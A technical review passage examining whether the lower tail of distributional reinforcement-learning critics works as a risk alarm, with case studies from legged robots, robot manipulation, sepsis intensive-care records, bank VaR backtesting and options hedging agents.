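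It is unclear what made the gap widen. To train the critic to recognize danger, the designers added large penalties for five warning signs, such as a steep tilt, but each penalty applies with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 per step. Even if a robot showed all five signs for 100 steps, a penalty would appear in only about 5% of its possible futures, too few to move the 25% quantile much. The gap probably responded to ordinary variation in how well the robots walked. It may still be a useful sign of difficult ground, but it does not estimate the risk of the rare events the designers had in mind.

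*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy whose level of caution the operator can change while the robot walks. During training, the critic's distribution is reweighted towards bad or good outcomes according to a risk setting, which the policy also receives as an input. The researchers commanded a real ANYmal robot to climb two steps and counted how often it refused, failed or succeeded.

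| Setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Bold | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

(These counts follow from the published percentages, which don't fit the number of tries that the text gives for each step.)

Refusing to climb is a form of abstention, and it was the right decision on the high step, where every attempt failed. On the low step, the cautious robot failed in four of its six attempts, while the bold one failed in three of eight. So the setting may change how the robot climbs as well as whether it tries, and a hesitant climb can be worse than a committed one. The operator also isn't shown the current risk. Schneider and colleagues leave open how well the learned distribution matches the true one.

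A successor, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), argues that maximising the tail directly can slow learning, because the critic gives little weight to good outcomes. Its method instead maximises the mean return subject to a limit on CVaR. The robot then adapts using a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and favours those that have worked well. This relies less on the critic's estimate for the current state, but the robot may have to perform poorly at first before it changes its behaviour.

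### The value function of π\*0.6

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a separate value function alongside it that outputs probabilities for 201 bins of possible return.

The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty at the end if the attempt fails. Dividing the returns by the task's maximum length puts them between −1 and 0. For a successful attempt, the bin represents the time left until completion, and failures belong near the bottom of the range. Suppose a task can take at most 1,000 steps, and the robot has a 90% chance of finishing in 300 more steps and a 10% chance of failing. If failures fall in the lowest bin, the distribution has 90% of its probability at −0.3 and 10%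 at −1, with a mean of −0.37. A robot that is certain to succeed in 370 steps has the same mean, so only the bins distinguish a slow robot from one at risk of failing.

Amin and colleagues trained the network on the returns of complete recorded attempts, without bootstrapping, so errors can't build up from state to state as they do in C51 or QR-DQN. But the recordings mix human demonstrations, attempts by older policies and attempts that a person corrected. If an attempt counts as a success after a person rescues it, the predicted distribution will understate the risk to a robot working alone.

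Policy training uses only the mean of this distribution. The training code uses it to work out whether each recorded action did better than a threshold, and the policy learns from that yes-or-no label. The full training method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on the hardest laundry task and on espresso, and roughly halved the failures. Amin and colleagues also plotted the mean value for a few recordings, where it dropped at mistakes, but they did not test the lower bins as an alarm. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) note in *ValueFormer* that no operator reads the yes-or-no label while the robot runs. A simple test would be to add up the probability in the failure bins at each step and check it against attempts left out of training.

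Similar critics give some reason for optimism. *ACRO* (2026) trains a critic to predict the distribution of the time to success for simulated robot arms. The critic's lowest estimate during an attempt separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.94 in one set of tasks and 0.97 in another. But that estimate can come from any point in the attempt, including the end, when the failure may already be obvious.

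Results on real robots are less stable. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a critic for a marker-insertion task. The critic's estimates over the last quarter of each attempt had AUROCs of 0.943 and 0.910 on two held-out sets. After another 25,000 training updates, these fell to 0.897 and 0.862, while the AUROC on the training data rose to 1.000. Checking the alarm only on training data would have missed this decline.

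### Few failures and little time

Many robot monitors use signals other than returns. For example, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual failure detector. These monitors face the same physical difficulties as a tail alarm.

Real robot failures are scarce, and careful operators stop them early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) had at most 11 failures to train on in one real task and 14 in another. With equally few simulated failures, its detectors reached median AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00, but comparable detectors on the real robot reached only 0.70 and 0.60, probably because the operator stopped each failing attempt early and the recordings contained only about two seconds of failure. A critic trained on such recordings would have the same problem, because they don't show how bad the outcome could have been.

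Engineers also can't reset a real robot and its surroundings exactly. Prasad's audit replayed each saved game state 2,000 times per action, whereas π\*0.6 still needs people to reset the scene after an attempt. Small differences can matter a lot. At Sa and colleagues' sandwich-making station, a robot completed eight of ten first sandwiches but five of ten second ones, made without anyone tidying up in between. Repeated trials from nominally the same state may therefore have different risks.

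The warnings also leave little time to react. Sa and colleagues trained one network to output both a smooth estimate of progress and a separate probability that something has gone wrong. When a disturbance made the robot skip the lettuce, the failure probability rose to 1.00 while the progress estimate barely moved. After training on records of human takeovers, the network typically raised the alarm 2.4 seconds before the operator took over, but its predictions still lagged the actual mistake by several seconds. Each check also initially took 266 milliseconds, and the robot had only about 100 milliseconds to compute its next movements, so Sa and colleagues had to cut the check to about 52 milliseconds.

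Finally, the backup action can fail. Stopping before the junction worked well for Hoel and colleagues' simulated truck, but a legged robot that stops halfway down a staircase may fall. Suppose the delivery robot's backup normally gives a return of 5 but has its own probability q of a crash worth −90. Its mean return is 5 − 95q, so switching is better than carrying on when

p > 5% + 0.95q.

With q = 4%, the threshold rises from 5% to 8.8%. The critic can't provide q, because it predicts returns under the usual policy, and q may change from one step of the staircase to the next. *RESCUE* (2026) directly measures the effects of different interventions by restoring a robot to saved states and comparing what it takes to complete the task after each one. Its results support judging a monitor together with the action it triggers.

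## Did tail estimates give earlier warnings in intensive-care records?

The most direct test of a learned tail as an alarm used hospital records. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained distributional critics on the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured how long before death an alarm based on CVaR would have sounded, and reported warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than with ordinary critics. Their critics did separate patients who died from survivors better than ordinary critics did. It is much less clear that the tail estimates were responsible, or that the 10-hour advantage would remain in a fair comparison.

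### Dead ends and two critics

The ordinary method comes from *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines a dead end as a state from which death is certain, whatever treatments follow. A patient may spend hours or days in one before dying. Old records rarely contain enough variety to show which treatment is best, so the method identifies treatments to avoid. For example, if a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end, clinicians should choose it at most 20% of the time.

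The method trains two critics without discounting. The death critic's reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the recovery critic's is +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Both estimate outcomes under the best possible care after the current treatment. A value of −0.3 from an exact death critic would mean at least a 30% chance of death, and at a dead end the value would be −1 for every treatment. Because every record ends in either death or recovery, an exact recovery critic would always output 1 plus the death critic's value, or 0.7 in this example. The recovery critic is therefore redundant in theory, but it is used to check for errors in the trained death critic.

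The 25 possible treatments combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The alarm takes each critic's median value over all 25 and sounds when both medians fall below their thresholds. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median because a critic's estimates can be badly wrong for treatments that rarely appear in the data, although the definition of a dead end would suggest using the best treatment's value. Because the alarm uses the median, a flagged patient may still have several promising treatments. Even the stricter of their two alarms, the "red" flag, requires a predicted death probability of only 25%, and they warn readers not to treat it as a literal dead end.

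Killian and colleagues replaced the ordinary critics with IQN critics and used the CVaR of each treatment's return distribution instead of the mean. They also added the penalty from conservative Q-learning, which lowers estimates for treatments missing from the data.

### Most of the gain came without the tail

The data covered 6,188 patients from the medical intensive-care unit of one Boston hospital, of whom 836 died. Each record spanned 12 to 72 hours in hourly steps. Killian and colleagues held out one fifth of the patients (1,070 survivors and 167 who died) for testing.

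A patient counted as flagged if the alarm sounded at any point. Varying the thresholds traced a ROC curve, which plots the share of deaths flagged against the share of survivors flagged. The area under this curve (AUROC) compares patients by their worst scores.

| Critic | No penalty | Conservative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Distributional | 0.774 | 0.791 |

The full method's area is 19% larger than the original method's. The "20%" improvement in detection in the paper's abstract comes from this difference and doesn't mean that the alarm caught 20% more deaths.

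The penalty alone accounts for 82% of the improvement in the area under the curve from 0.663 to 0.791. Learning a distribution after that adds only 0.02, which is about the standard error of a single area with 167 deaths. A paired comparison on the same patients would be more precise, but it still wouldn't account for variation between training runs.

That variation could be large. When Killian and colleagues retrained the full method on 75% of the training data, its area was 0.702, compared with 0.791 on all of it. Going from 25% to 75% had made no difference. The results also depended heavily on the penalty's weight, which they tuned to 0.035. At weights above 0.2, the distributional method did worse than the original scalar one.

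The paper is also inconsistent about whether the distributional figures are averages over all CVaR levels or results from the best level. A later table lists the same 0.791 as a maximum. If the figures are maxima, each distributional critic was reported at the best of 50 levels on the test patients, which gave it an advantage over the scalar critics, which had only one score each.

### An earlier alarm or a more sensitive one?

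The only reward is for death or recovery, so an exact mean already determines the CVaR, which for the death critic is −min(1, p/α) at level α if the probability of death is p. Killian and colleagues set the distributional alarm's thresholds at −0.5 for the death critic and 0.5 for the recovery critic. With exact critics, it would sound when

p/α ≥ 0.5, that is, when p ≥ α/2.

At the 10% level, the distributional alarm's threshold corresponds to a death probability of 5%. The scalar alarm's thresholds were −0.15 and 0.85, which both correspond to a death probability of 15%. Even with perfect critics, the distributional alarm would therefore sound earlier in a patient who was slowly getting worse.

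The scalar thresholds also came from the 2021 study, which used four-hour steps and different patients. Killian and colleagues chose the distributional thresholds using their own validation patients.

The paper's appendix lists the share of patients each alarm never flagged. The table below shows the share each alarm flagged at least once, and the death rate among flagged patients, calculated from the appendix figures.

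| Alarm | Threshold if the critics were exact | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Death rate among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 15% | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| Distributional, 100% level (the mean) | 50% | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| Distributional, 50% level | 25% | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| Distributional, 10% level | 5% | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| Distributional, 5% level | 2.5% | 95% | 80% | 16% |

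At the 10% level, the alarm flags nearly all the patients who die, but also most of those who survive. Only 17% of flagged patients die, compared with 13.5% of the whole test set. Lower levels gave the longest lead over the scalar alarm, but they also produced the most false alarms.

Tail estimates also flagged survivors earlier than the scalar method did, by a number of hours similar to that for patients who died. A more sensitive threshold would have this effect. If the tail estimates were better at recognising dying patients, the gain in warning time should be larger for those patients than for survivors.

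The table also shows that the learned values are poorly calibrated. An alarm at a 50% death probability should flag fewer patients than one at 15%, but the distributional alarm at the 100% level flags more. If its probabilities were accurate, at least half of the patients it flagged would have died, but only 36% did. The conservative penalty pushes values down, and the training batches might too, because they contained extra deaths to make up for their rarity. The median treatment may also have been worse than the one the patient received.

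A toy experiment in the same paper has the same problem. An agent moves around a grid in which one zone is a dead end, so the correct answer is known. Over 10,000 runs, the distributional alarm sounded three steps earlier on average than the scalar one, again with thresholds of −0.5 and −0.15. But both policies in those runs were designed to head into the dead-end zone, so the experiment measured how early the alarms came but not how often they were false.

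### The case for learning a distribution

Killian and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic is too optimistic about risky states, and that a distribution lets clinicians choose how cautious the alarm should be. If critics were exact, clinicians could get the same control by moving the alarm threshold on an ordinary critic. In practice critics make errors, and the distributional method had a better ROC curve than the ordinary one at every CVaR level they tried. Even without the penalty, the area under its curve was 0.774, compared with 0.663 for the ordinary method.

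This advantage also appears at the 100% level, where the CVaR is the mean, so learning the distribution may have improved the estimates of the mean, much as distributional critics raised average scores on Atari. That would be a good reason to train such a critic, but it would not show that its lower tail provides any warning beyond what its mean provides.

Even with a tenth of the training patients, the distributional method's area was 0.685, higher than the scalar method's with all of them. However, only the distributional method had the conservative penalty, so this comparison can't separate the penalty's effect from that of learning a distribution. Scalar values can also track mortality. In *medDreamer* (2025), a treatment-planning system for intensive care, patients with lower expected returns had higher observed mortality, both in sepsis and on mechanical ventilation.

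### A comparison at equal false-alarm rates

The ROC curves compare how many deaths each method catches at the same false-alarm rate, but they don't account for timing, so a flag one hour before death counts as much as one 30 hours before. The lead times show how early each method raised a flag, but at very different false-alarm rates.

A fair test would set each alarm's threshold on validation patients so that every alarm flags the same share of survivors, say 11%, and then compare deaths caught and hours of warning on the test patients. The comparison should include the scalar critic with the penalty and the distributional critic's own mean. If the 10-hour lead disappeared, it came from the threshold. If it remained against the original scalar critic but not against the other two, the penalty or the training method would explain it. Only a lead over the distributional critic's own mean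 would show that the tail helped.

The published counts allow a rough version of this test for detection. If a hospital ignored a random third of the patients flagged at the 100% level, the remaining flags would cover 11% of survivors and 39% of patients who died, almost the same as the scalar alarm's 11% and 41%. Raising the threshold should work better than ignoring patients at random, but these counts don't show by how much.

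The test also has to account for patients who never receive a flag, because the scalar alarm missed 59% of the deaths. If the average lead time covers only patients flagged by both methods, it leaves out most of the patients who died. If it includes the others, the result depends on what alarm time the analyst assigns when a method never flagged the patient.

### What old records can't show about acting on an alarm

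No clinician saw these alarms, so the records can't show what would have happened if someone had responded. An alarm counts as false if the patient survived and as a success if the patient died. But a survivor may have been close to death and recovered because of treatment, and a patient who died may have been beyond help. If the patient was already in a dead end, the alarm was by definition too late, and Fatemi and colleagues note that the states just before a dead end are the most important to flag.

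The outcomes are ambiguous. In the 2021 study, "death" means the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive, which can be the moment when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. An alarm could partly be predicting such decisions. Killian and colleagues counted only deaths within 48 hours of the last observation, so a patient who died a week later would count as a survivor. Their records also include only patients who developed sepsis. An alarm on a whole ward would monitor many patients who never develop it, and its false-alarm rate there is unknown.

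Clinicians may also have recognised the danger before the alarm. In the 2021 study, doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply 4 to 8 hours before the first flag. Killian and colleagues' critics take as inputs whether the patient is on a ventilator and which measurements staff took each hour, so their estimates can reflect a clinician's suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how much this can matter. When researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the tool gave higher risk scores to just 53% of the patients who got sepsis.

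An algorithm that warns earlier than another algorithm may therefore still warn later than a doctor would. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis, which Killian and colleagues used to select their patients.

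Researchers can reweight old records to resemble a new treatment policy, but few patients may have received similar care. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, the weighting left the equivalent of 3 patients out of 2,531.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied a standard check from medical statistics to the sepsis treatment problem. After reweighting, patients who received different treatments should have similar measured characteristics. If they don't, an unrecorded factor may have influenced their treatment, or the model of how clinicians chose it may be wrong. With 25 possible treatments at each step, there are already 390,625 possible treatment histories after four steps, which makes the check very noisy. Spear and colleagues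 concluded that the existing studies can't count as statistically robust, because either they have a high risk of bias or the check is inadequate for such long sequences.

This criticism matters a great deal for the claim that a patient could not have been saved, or that a particular treatment caused this. It matters less for an alarm that only predicts who will die under current care, because a prediction can be accurate without identifying causes. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments.

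### Clinical work since 2023

When a journal accepted the 2023 paper, Killian wrote that the team was working with several clinical collaborators on how best to use the method. In April 2026, Killian's project page still listed only the 2021 and 2023 papers. No independent replication or prospective trial of the distributional alarm appears to have followed.

Later clinical studies have mostly used reinforcement learning to choose treatments, and neither of the two described here tests an alarm. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applied a distributional method to managing blood sugar. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a retrospective study from 2026, used patient records to learn steroid doses. Its main reward depends on survival,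 as in the dead-end studies.

Hospitals have used other sepsis alerts in patient care, though trials are still uncommon. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured clinical outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised studies. In one, of 598 emergency patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

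The second trial, at a hospital in Thailand, tested a machine-learning alert with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, well above any in the dead-end studies. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

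## What has trading and hedging shown?

An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a set date. Suppose a bank sells a client the right to buy 100 shares at today's price. If the share price rises, the bank loses money on the option, so it buys some shares to offset the loss. The number of shares it buys depends on the option's delta, which is how much the option's value per share changes when the share price rises by $1. At a delta of 0.5, the bank buys 50 shares, and a small price change then has equal and opposite effects on the shares and the option. Delta hedging means trading shares to keep this balance.

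The balance is imperfect because delta changes with the price. If delta rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 as the price jumps by $10, the bank owes $650 more on the option but gains only $500 on its shares, a net loss of $150. It also loses $150 if delta falls steadily to 0.2 as the price drops by $10. Trading more often reduces the losses from gradual moves, but every trade has a cost. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn how much to hedge. Its reward is each day's combined profit or loss on the options and shares, minus trading costs, so its return is the total profit over the hedging period.

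The lower tail of a hedging critic is attractive because it is an amount of money, and banks already report VaR and expected shortfall (the finance name for CVaR). Recorded data is also more useful for testing policies in trading than in robotics or medicine. If the agent's trades are too small to move the market, engineers can replay recorded prices under any policy and see what it would have earned, whereas intensive-care records can't show what another treatment would have done.

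### Counting exceptions

Banks test their VaR estimates by counting exceptions, the days on which they lose more than the VaR. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, sets out the current procedure in its *Internal models approach*. Each bank predicts the 1% quantile of its next-day profit and compares it with the actual profit over 250 trading days. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

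Kupiec's test, a standard one from 1995, measures whether a count is compatible with the stated rate. For x exceptions in n days and a stated rate p, the statistic is

2 × ln[ (x/n)ˣ (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ / (pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ) ].

The fraction compares the likelihood of the result at the observed rate with its likelihood at the stated rate. A value above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level. Over 250 days at p = 1%, five exceptions give 1.96 and seven give 5.50. Zero exceptions give 5.03, so the test also rejects a model that has none in that period.

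The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the probability of each number of exceptions, which can be used to check how well Kupiec's test works. An accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%. The test rejects a model in both cases, so it rejects accurate models 9.5% of the time instead of 5%, because the 3.84 cutoff is only approximate for such small counts. The test also passes a model with twice as many exceptions as it should have about 76% of the time.

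The Basel Committee sorts models into three zones because no single pass mark keeps both kinds of error low. The table shows how often a model falls in each zone if exceptions on different days are independent.

| True rate of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
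| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank in the green zone multiplies its modelled capital requirement by 1.5. The multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone and reaches 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model.

Individual trading desks are allowed more exceptions, but the consequence of exceeding the limit is stricter. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level, has to calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of its own model. Even if a desk's losses exceed its 1% VaR five times as often as they should, it will have 12 or fewer exceptions in about half of all years.

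Engineers could do the same for a learned alarm by deciding in advance how many exceptions will make them stop relying on it. Two details of the rules are also worth copying. A day with a missing prediction counts as an exception, so a model can't improve its record by failing to produce an output. Banks also count exceptions twice, once using their actual profits and once using the profits they would have made by keeping the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the larger count applies.

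The second count matters because VaR is calculated for fixed positions, and trading during the day can hide or create losses. Similarly, a person who grabs a delivery robot before every crash would hide its critic's errors.

Banks use a one-day horizon, which gives them 250 results a year. A critic that predicts the total profit over 40 days can be checked against only about six non-overlapping results a year, so collecting 250 would take 40 years. An engineer could train a second critic on the next day's profit alone, which would be much easier to check but would miss dangers that build up over weeks.

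### Exceptions that come together

Four exceptions in 250 days put a bank in the green zone even if they fall on four days in a row. If the exceptions fell on random days, the chance of this would be about one in 640,000. A more likely explanation is that the market became turbulent and the model did not adjust.

Christoffersen's 1998 test checks for this pattern by comparing the rate of exceptions on days after an exception with the rate on other days. Here the rates are three in four and one in 245. The test statistic is 23.5, above the same cutoff of 3.84.

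A clustering test can reveal a danger that is missing from a critic's input. The delivery robot that can't sense ice predicts a 3% crash probability every day, which is correct over a year, so overall coverage looks fine. But if the robot makes several trips a day, a crash shows that the day is icy, and the probability of another crash on the next trip is 30%. The test can detect this clustering if there are enough crashes, but it doesn't identify the missing information.

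### Scoring expected shortfall

The Basel rules base capital on expected shortfall but count exceptions to VaR, and a count ignores the size of the losses.

Expected shortfall is harder to test because no loss function works for it alone, as Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, explain with reference to a proof by Ziegel. A suitable loss function would be lowest on average at the correct forecast, as the pinball loss is for a quantile. The delivery robot shows why this is impossible. Its 5% CVaR is −50. A second robot that always earns −50 has the same CVaR. With a suitable loss function, −50 would be the best forecast on either robot's trips, and therefore also on an equal mixture of both. But in the mixture, 1.5% of trips return −90 and 50% return −50, so the correct CVaR is

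(0.015 × (−90) + 0.035 × (−50)) / 0.05 = −62.

The loss function would favour the wrong answer.

The two robots have different 5% quantiles, 10 and −50, so including the quantile in the forecast removes the contradiction. Loss functions exist for the pair, but Cherrat and colleagues point out that the user has to fix the tail levels in advance.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR also provides a simple check. With a predicted 5% quantile q, an engineer computes for each trip

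q − max(q − return, 0) / 0.05.

The average equals the true CVaR if q is correct and cannot exceed it if q is wrong. For the delivery robot with q = 10, a safe trip gives 10 and a crash gives −1,990, so the average is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−1,990) = −50. If the observed average is well below the critic's predicted CVaR, either that CVaR is too optimistic or q is wrong. Counting exceptions helps to tell which. The check needs many trips because a few crashes dominate the average.

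### An options market maker

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, tested a hedging agent on real prices. A market maker buys and sells options on request and has to hedge the resulting positions. The agent hedged a changing collection of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for 40 trading days at a time. Each day it chose what fraction of the delta hedge to hold.

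The agent trained on data from 1996 to 2017. Two critics each predicted 99 quantiles, and the agent learned to maximise the average of the lowest five, the critics' estimate of the 5% CVaR. Chen and colleagues ran it on data from January 2018 to August 2023. They grouped the 40-day periods by whether the index rose or fell and whether its volatility was in the top tenth. The table gives the average profit in the worst 5% of periods in each group, pooled over five training runs.

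| Market | Agent | Delta hedging | Agent's tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | −184.0 | −201.9 | 8.9% smaller |
| Calmer and falling | −64.6 | −67.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Volatile and rising | −134.6 | −122.5 | 9.9% larger |
| Calmer and rising | −54.7 | −50.9 | 7.4% larger |
| All | −77.7 | −80.2 | 3.1% smaller |

The agent tended to hold fewer shares than the delta hedge, which helps when prices fall and hurts when they rise. Chen and colleagues compare this to insurance, with an average premium of 0.65 per period. An operator can't know in advance which row of the table the next 40 days will match, so trying for the 8.9% also means risking the 9.9%.

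The agent did 1.2 points better than it would have by holding a constant bet against the market at its average size. Its total gain of 2.5 points was about twice that of the best of six simple rules tuned on the training years. But the evidence for any gain is thin. The test contains 1,386 starting dates but only about 35 periods that don't overlap, so a 5% tail contains fewer than two of them. Resampling the test in 63-day blocks to account for the overlap gives a 95% interval for the gain of −2.1 to 8.1 points.

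The training data mattered more than the learning method alone. Agents trained in a simulator with constant volatility and no market crashes did 1.0% worse than delta hedging. Training in a simulator with changing volatility led to a gain of 1.1%, and training on real price histories with formula-based option prices led to a gain of 1.9%. Three runs on fully historical data averaged a gain of 3.3%.

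### Nobody checked the market maker's predicted tail

All these figures are profits the agent made. Chen and colleagues did not compare them with the profits its critics predicted, so the study shows that the learned tail helped the agent choose hedges, but not that a predicted value of −80 was accurate.

An alarm based on the critics' predictions would probably have had clustered exceptions, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days and the critics did not receive the current volatility. Their only information about the situation was the index level relative to the start of the period and the combined delta of the clients' options. Chen and colleagues kept the input this small to avoid overfitting to a few historical crises, but it also left out the number of days remaining. On the first day of a period, the critics predicted the same distribution for the same delta and hedge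 whether the market was calm or crashing.

Chen and colleagues also took the lower of the two critics' values at every quantile, which pushes the predicted tail below what either critic learned.

Chen and colleagues trained one agent for both the 1% VaR and the 1% CVaR because, with 99 quantiles, the lowest quantile is the 1% VaR and also the only value available for the 1% CVaR. This agent made a larger bet against the market than any of their other agents but improved the 1% VaR by only 0.4 points, with individual runs between −0.6 and 2.0.

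### One critic read under nine preferences

Cherrat and colleagues compared the tail of a critic's predicted distribution with simulated results. They simulated a trader who has sold one 30-day option and can adjust the hedge on ten dates. They trained the critic on the profits from a fixed hedging policy, without specifying any risk preference. They then used its 64 quantiles to calculate nine risk measures for the starting state and compared each with the same measure calculated from 200,000 new price paths.

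The error grew as the measure put more weight on bad outcomes. It was between 0.6% and 3.8% for measures close to the mean, about 12% for the 1% CVaR, and 20% to 21% for the most extreme measure, an entropic utility whose weight on each outcome grows exponentially with the loss. All nine values were too optimistic. If the true CVaR is −100 and the critic outputs −88, an alarm set at −90 would not go off.

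Conditions were favourable because the policy never changed, the test paths came from the same simulator as the training paths, and the critic only had to be accurate in one state. The optimism may come partly from using only 64 quantiles. The lowest is at the 0.8% level, and for a normal distribution centred on zero, using it as the 1% CVaR would understate the loss by 9%.

Cherrat and colleagues also worked out how the choice of measure affects the amount of data needed. A CVaR at level *a* uses only the worst fraction *a* of the simulated paths, so 4,096 paths provide about as much information for the 10% CVaR as 410 would for the mean. Historical data is much more limited. The 22 years of training data in the market-maker study contain about 139 non-overlapping 40-day periods, and only seven fall in the worst 5%.

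### Why choosing a hedge is easier

In another experiment, Cherrat and colleagues used a critic to choose trades. The trader could buy or sell only in blocks of a tenth of a share and paid a fee for each trade. Their critic described a delta hedge rounded to these blocks. On each date, a planner combined the critic with a model of the next price change to value every possible holding and picked the best.

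With four versions of the entropic utility, the planner closed 79% to 95% of the gap between the rounded delta hedge and a near-optimal hedge. It traded at most 2.4 times per path on average, compared with 7.0 for the delta hedge. For the 10% CVaR, it closed 86% of the gap.

The planner only has to rank the options correctly, so an error shared equally by all of them doesn't affect its choice. Suppose two holdings have true values of −5 and −6, and the critic overestimates both by 1. It outputs −4 and −5, and the planner still picks the better holding. But an alarm set to go off below −4.5 would fail to do so, because the critic's estimate for that holding is −4.

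The two experiments used different critics and trading rules, so they don't show how well one critic does at both tasks. The planner's model of the next price change also contributed to the results. Planning did not always succeed. For the average of the worst half of outcomes, it closed only 28% of the gap, and repeating the procedure reduced this to 3%.

Cherrat and colleagues also tested nested CVaR, which is applied on every date instead of once to the total profit. The resulting hedge was 8.4% worse by the original measure. Nested CVaR also depends on how often the trader adjusts the hedge. For a delta hedge without trading costs, increasing the number of trading dates from 5 to 100 improved the CVaR of the worst half from −0.64 to −0.15, but the nested version worsened from −0.93 to −1.32. A monitor that used nested CVaR could therefore report growing danger only because the trader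 had started adjusting the hedge more often.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Financial losses often have heavier tails than a bell curve. The tail index describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With an index of 1.4, doubling the size of a large loss makes it only about 2.6 times rarer. The variance is also infinite, so halving the error of an average takes about 11 times as many observations, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

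Heavy tails also widen the gap between VaR and expected shortfall. At the 5% level, expected shortfall is 1.25 times VaR for a bell curve centred on zero, but 3.5 times VaR for a pure power-law tail with an index of 1.4. With such a tail, a model that assumed a bell curve could pass every test that counts losses beyond VaR and still understate their average size by almost two thirds.

Early work on this problem tried to keep extreme rewards from distorting estimates of the average. Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav (2020), in *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk*, gave learners a choice between actions with average rewards of 2.0 and 1.5, with random variation taken from daily S&P 500 returns. An ordinary learner passed their test of reliable convergence in 42% of cases, a distributional learner in 1%, and their own method in all cases. Their method learns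 the immediate reward separately from the value of the next state, and it estimates the average reward with a formula that gives outliers almost no weight.

*Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) gives an example with a tail index of 1.4 in which ordinary bootstrapping fails to converge. Limiting each update to a maximum size that changes during training restores convergence, even when the variance is infinite.

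Both remedies reduce the influence of extreme rewards. That is sensible for choosing the action with the best average return, but a system that warns of tail risk has to learn from those extreme rewards. Plain quantile updates already ignore the size of the prediction error, but quantile critics are still trained on few observations in the far tail.

### Fitting a curve to the far tail

Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024), in *EX-DRL*, tried to fill in the far tail with a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard curve for losses beyond a high threshold. Under this curve, the probability that a loss exceeds the threshold by more than x, once it has passed it, is

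(1 + εx/σ)^(−1/ε).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ε sets how heavy the tail is. As ε approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential.

Suppose the 5% quantile is −10 and σ is 2. With ε = 0.25, the 1% quantile is −14.0 and the 0.1% quantile is −23.3. With an exponential tail, they are −13.2 and −17.8. So two curves that are barely distinguishable from the data at 1% can give very different predictions at 0.1%.

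EX-DRL replaces the lowest 5% of the critic's training target with this curve and draws extra samples from it. But it fits the curve to the critic's own lowest quantiles, not to observed losses, so the extra samples smooth and extend the tail without adding information about how large real losses are. The method also requires ε above zero, so it always predicts a heavy tail with no worst possible loss. For the delivery robot, whose worst return is −90, it would predict returns below −90, which can't happen.

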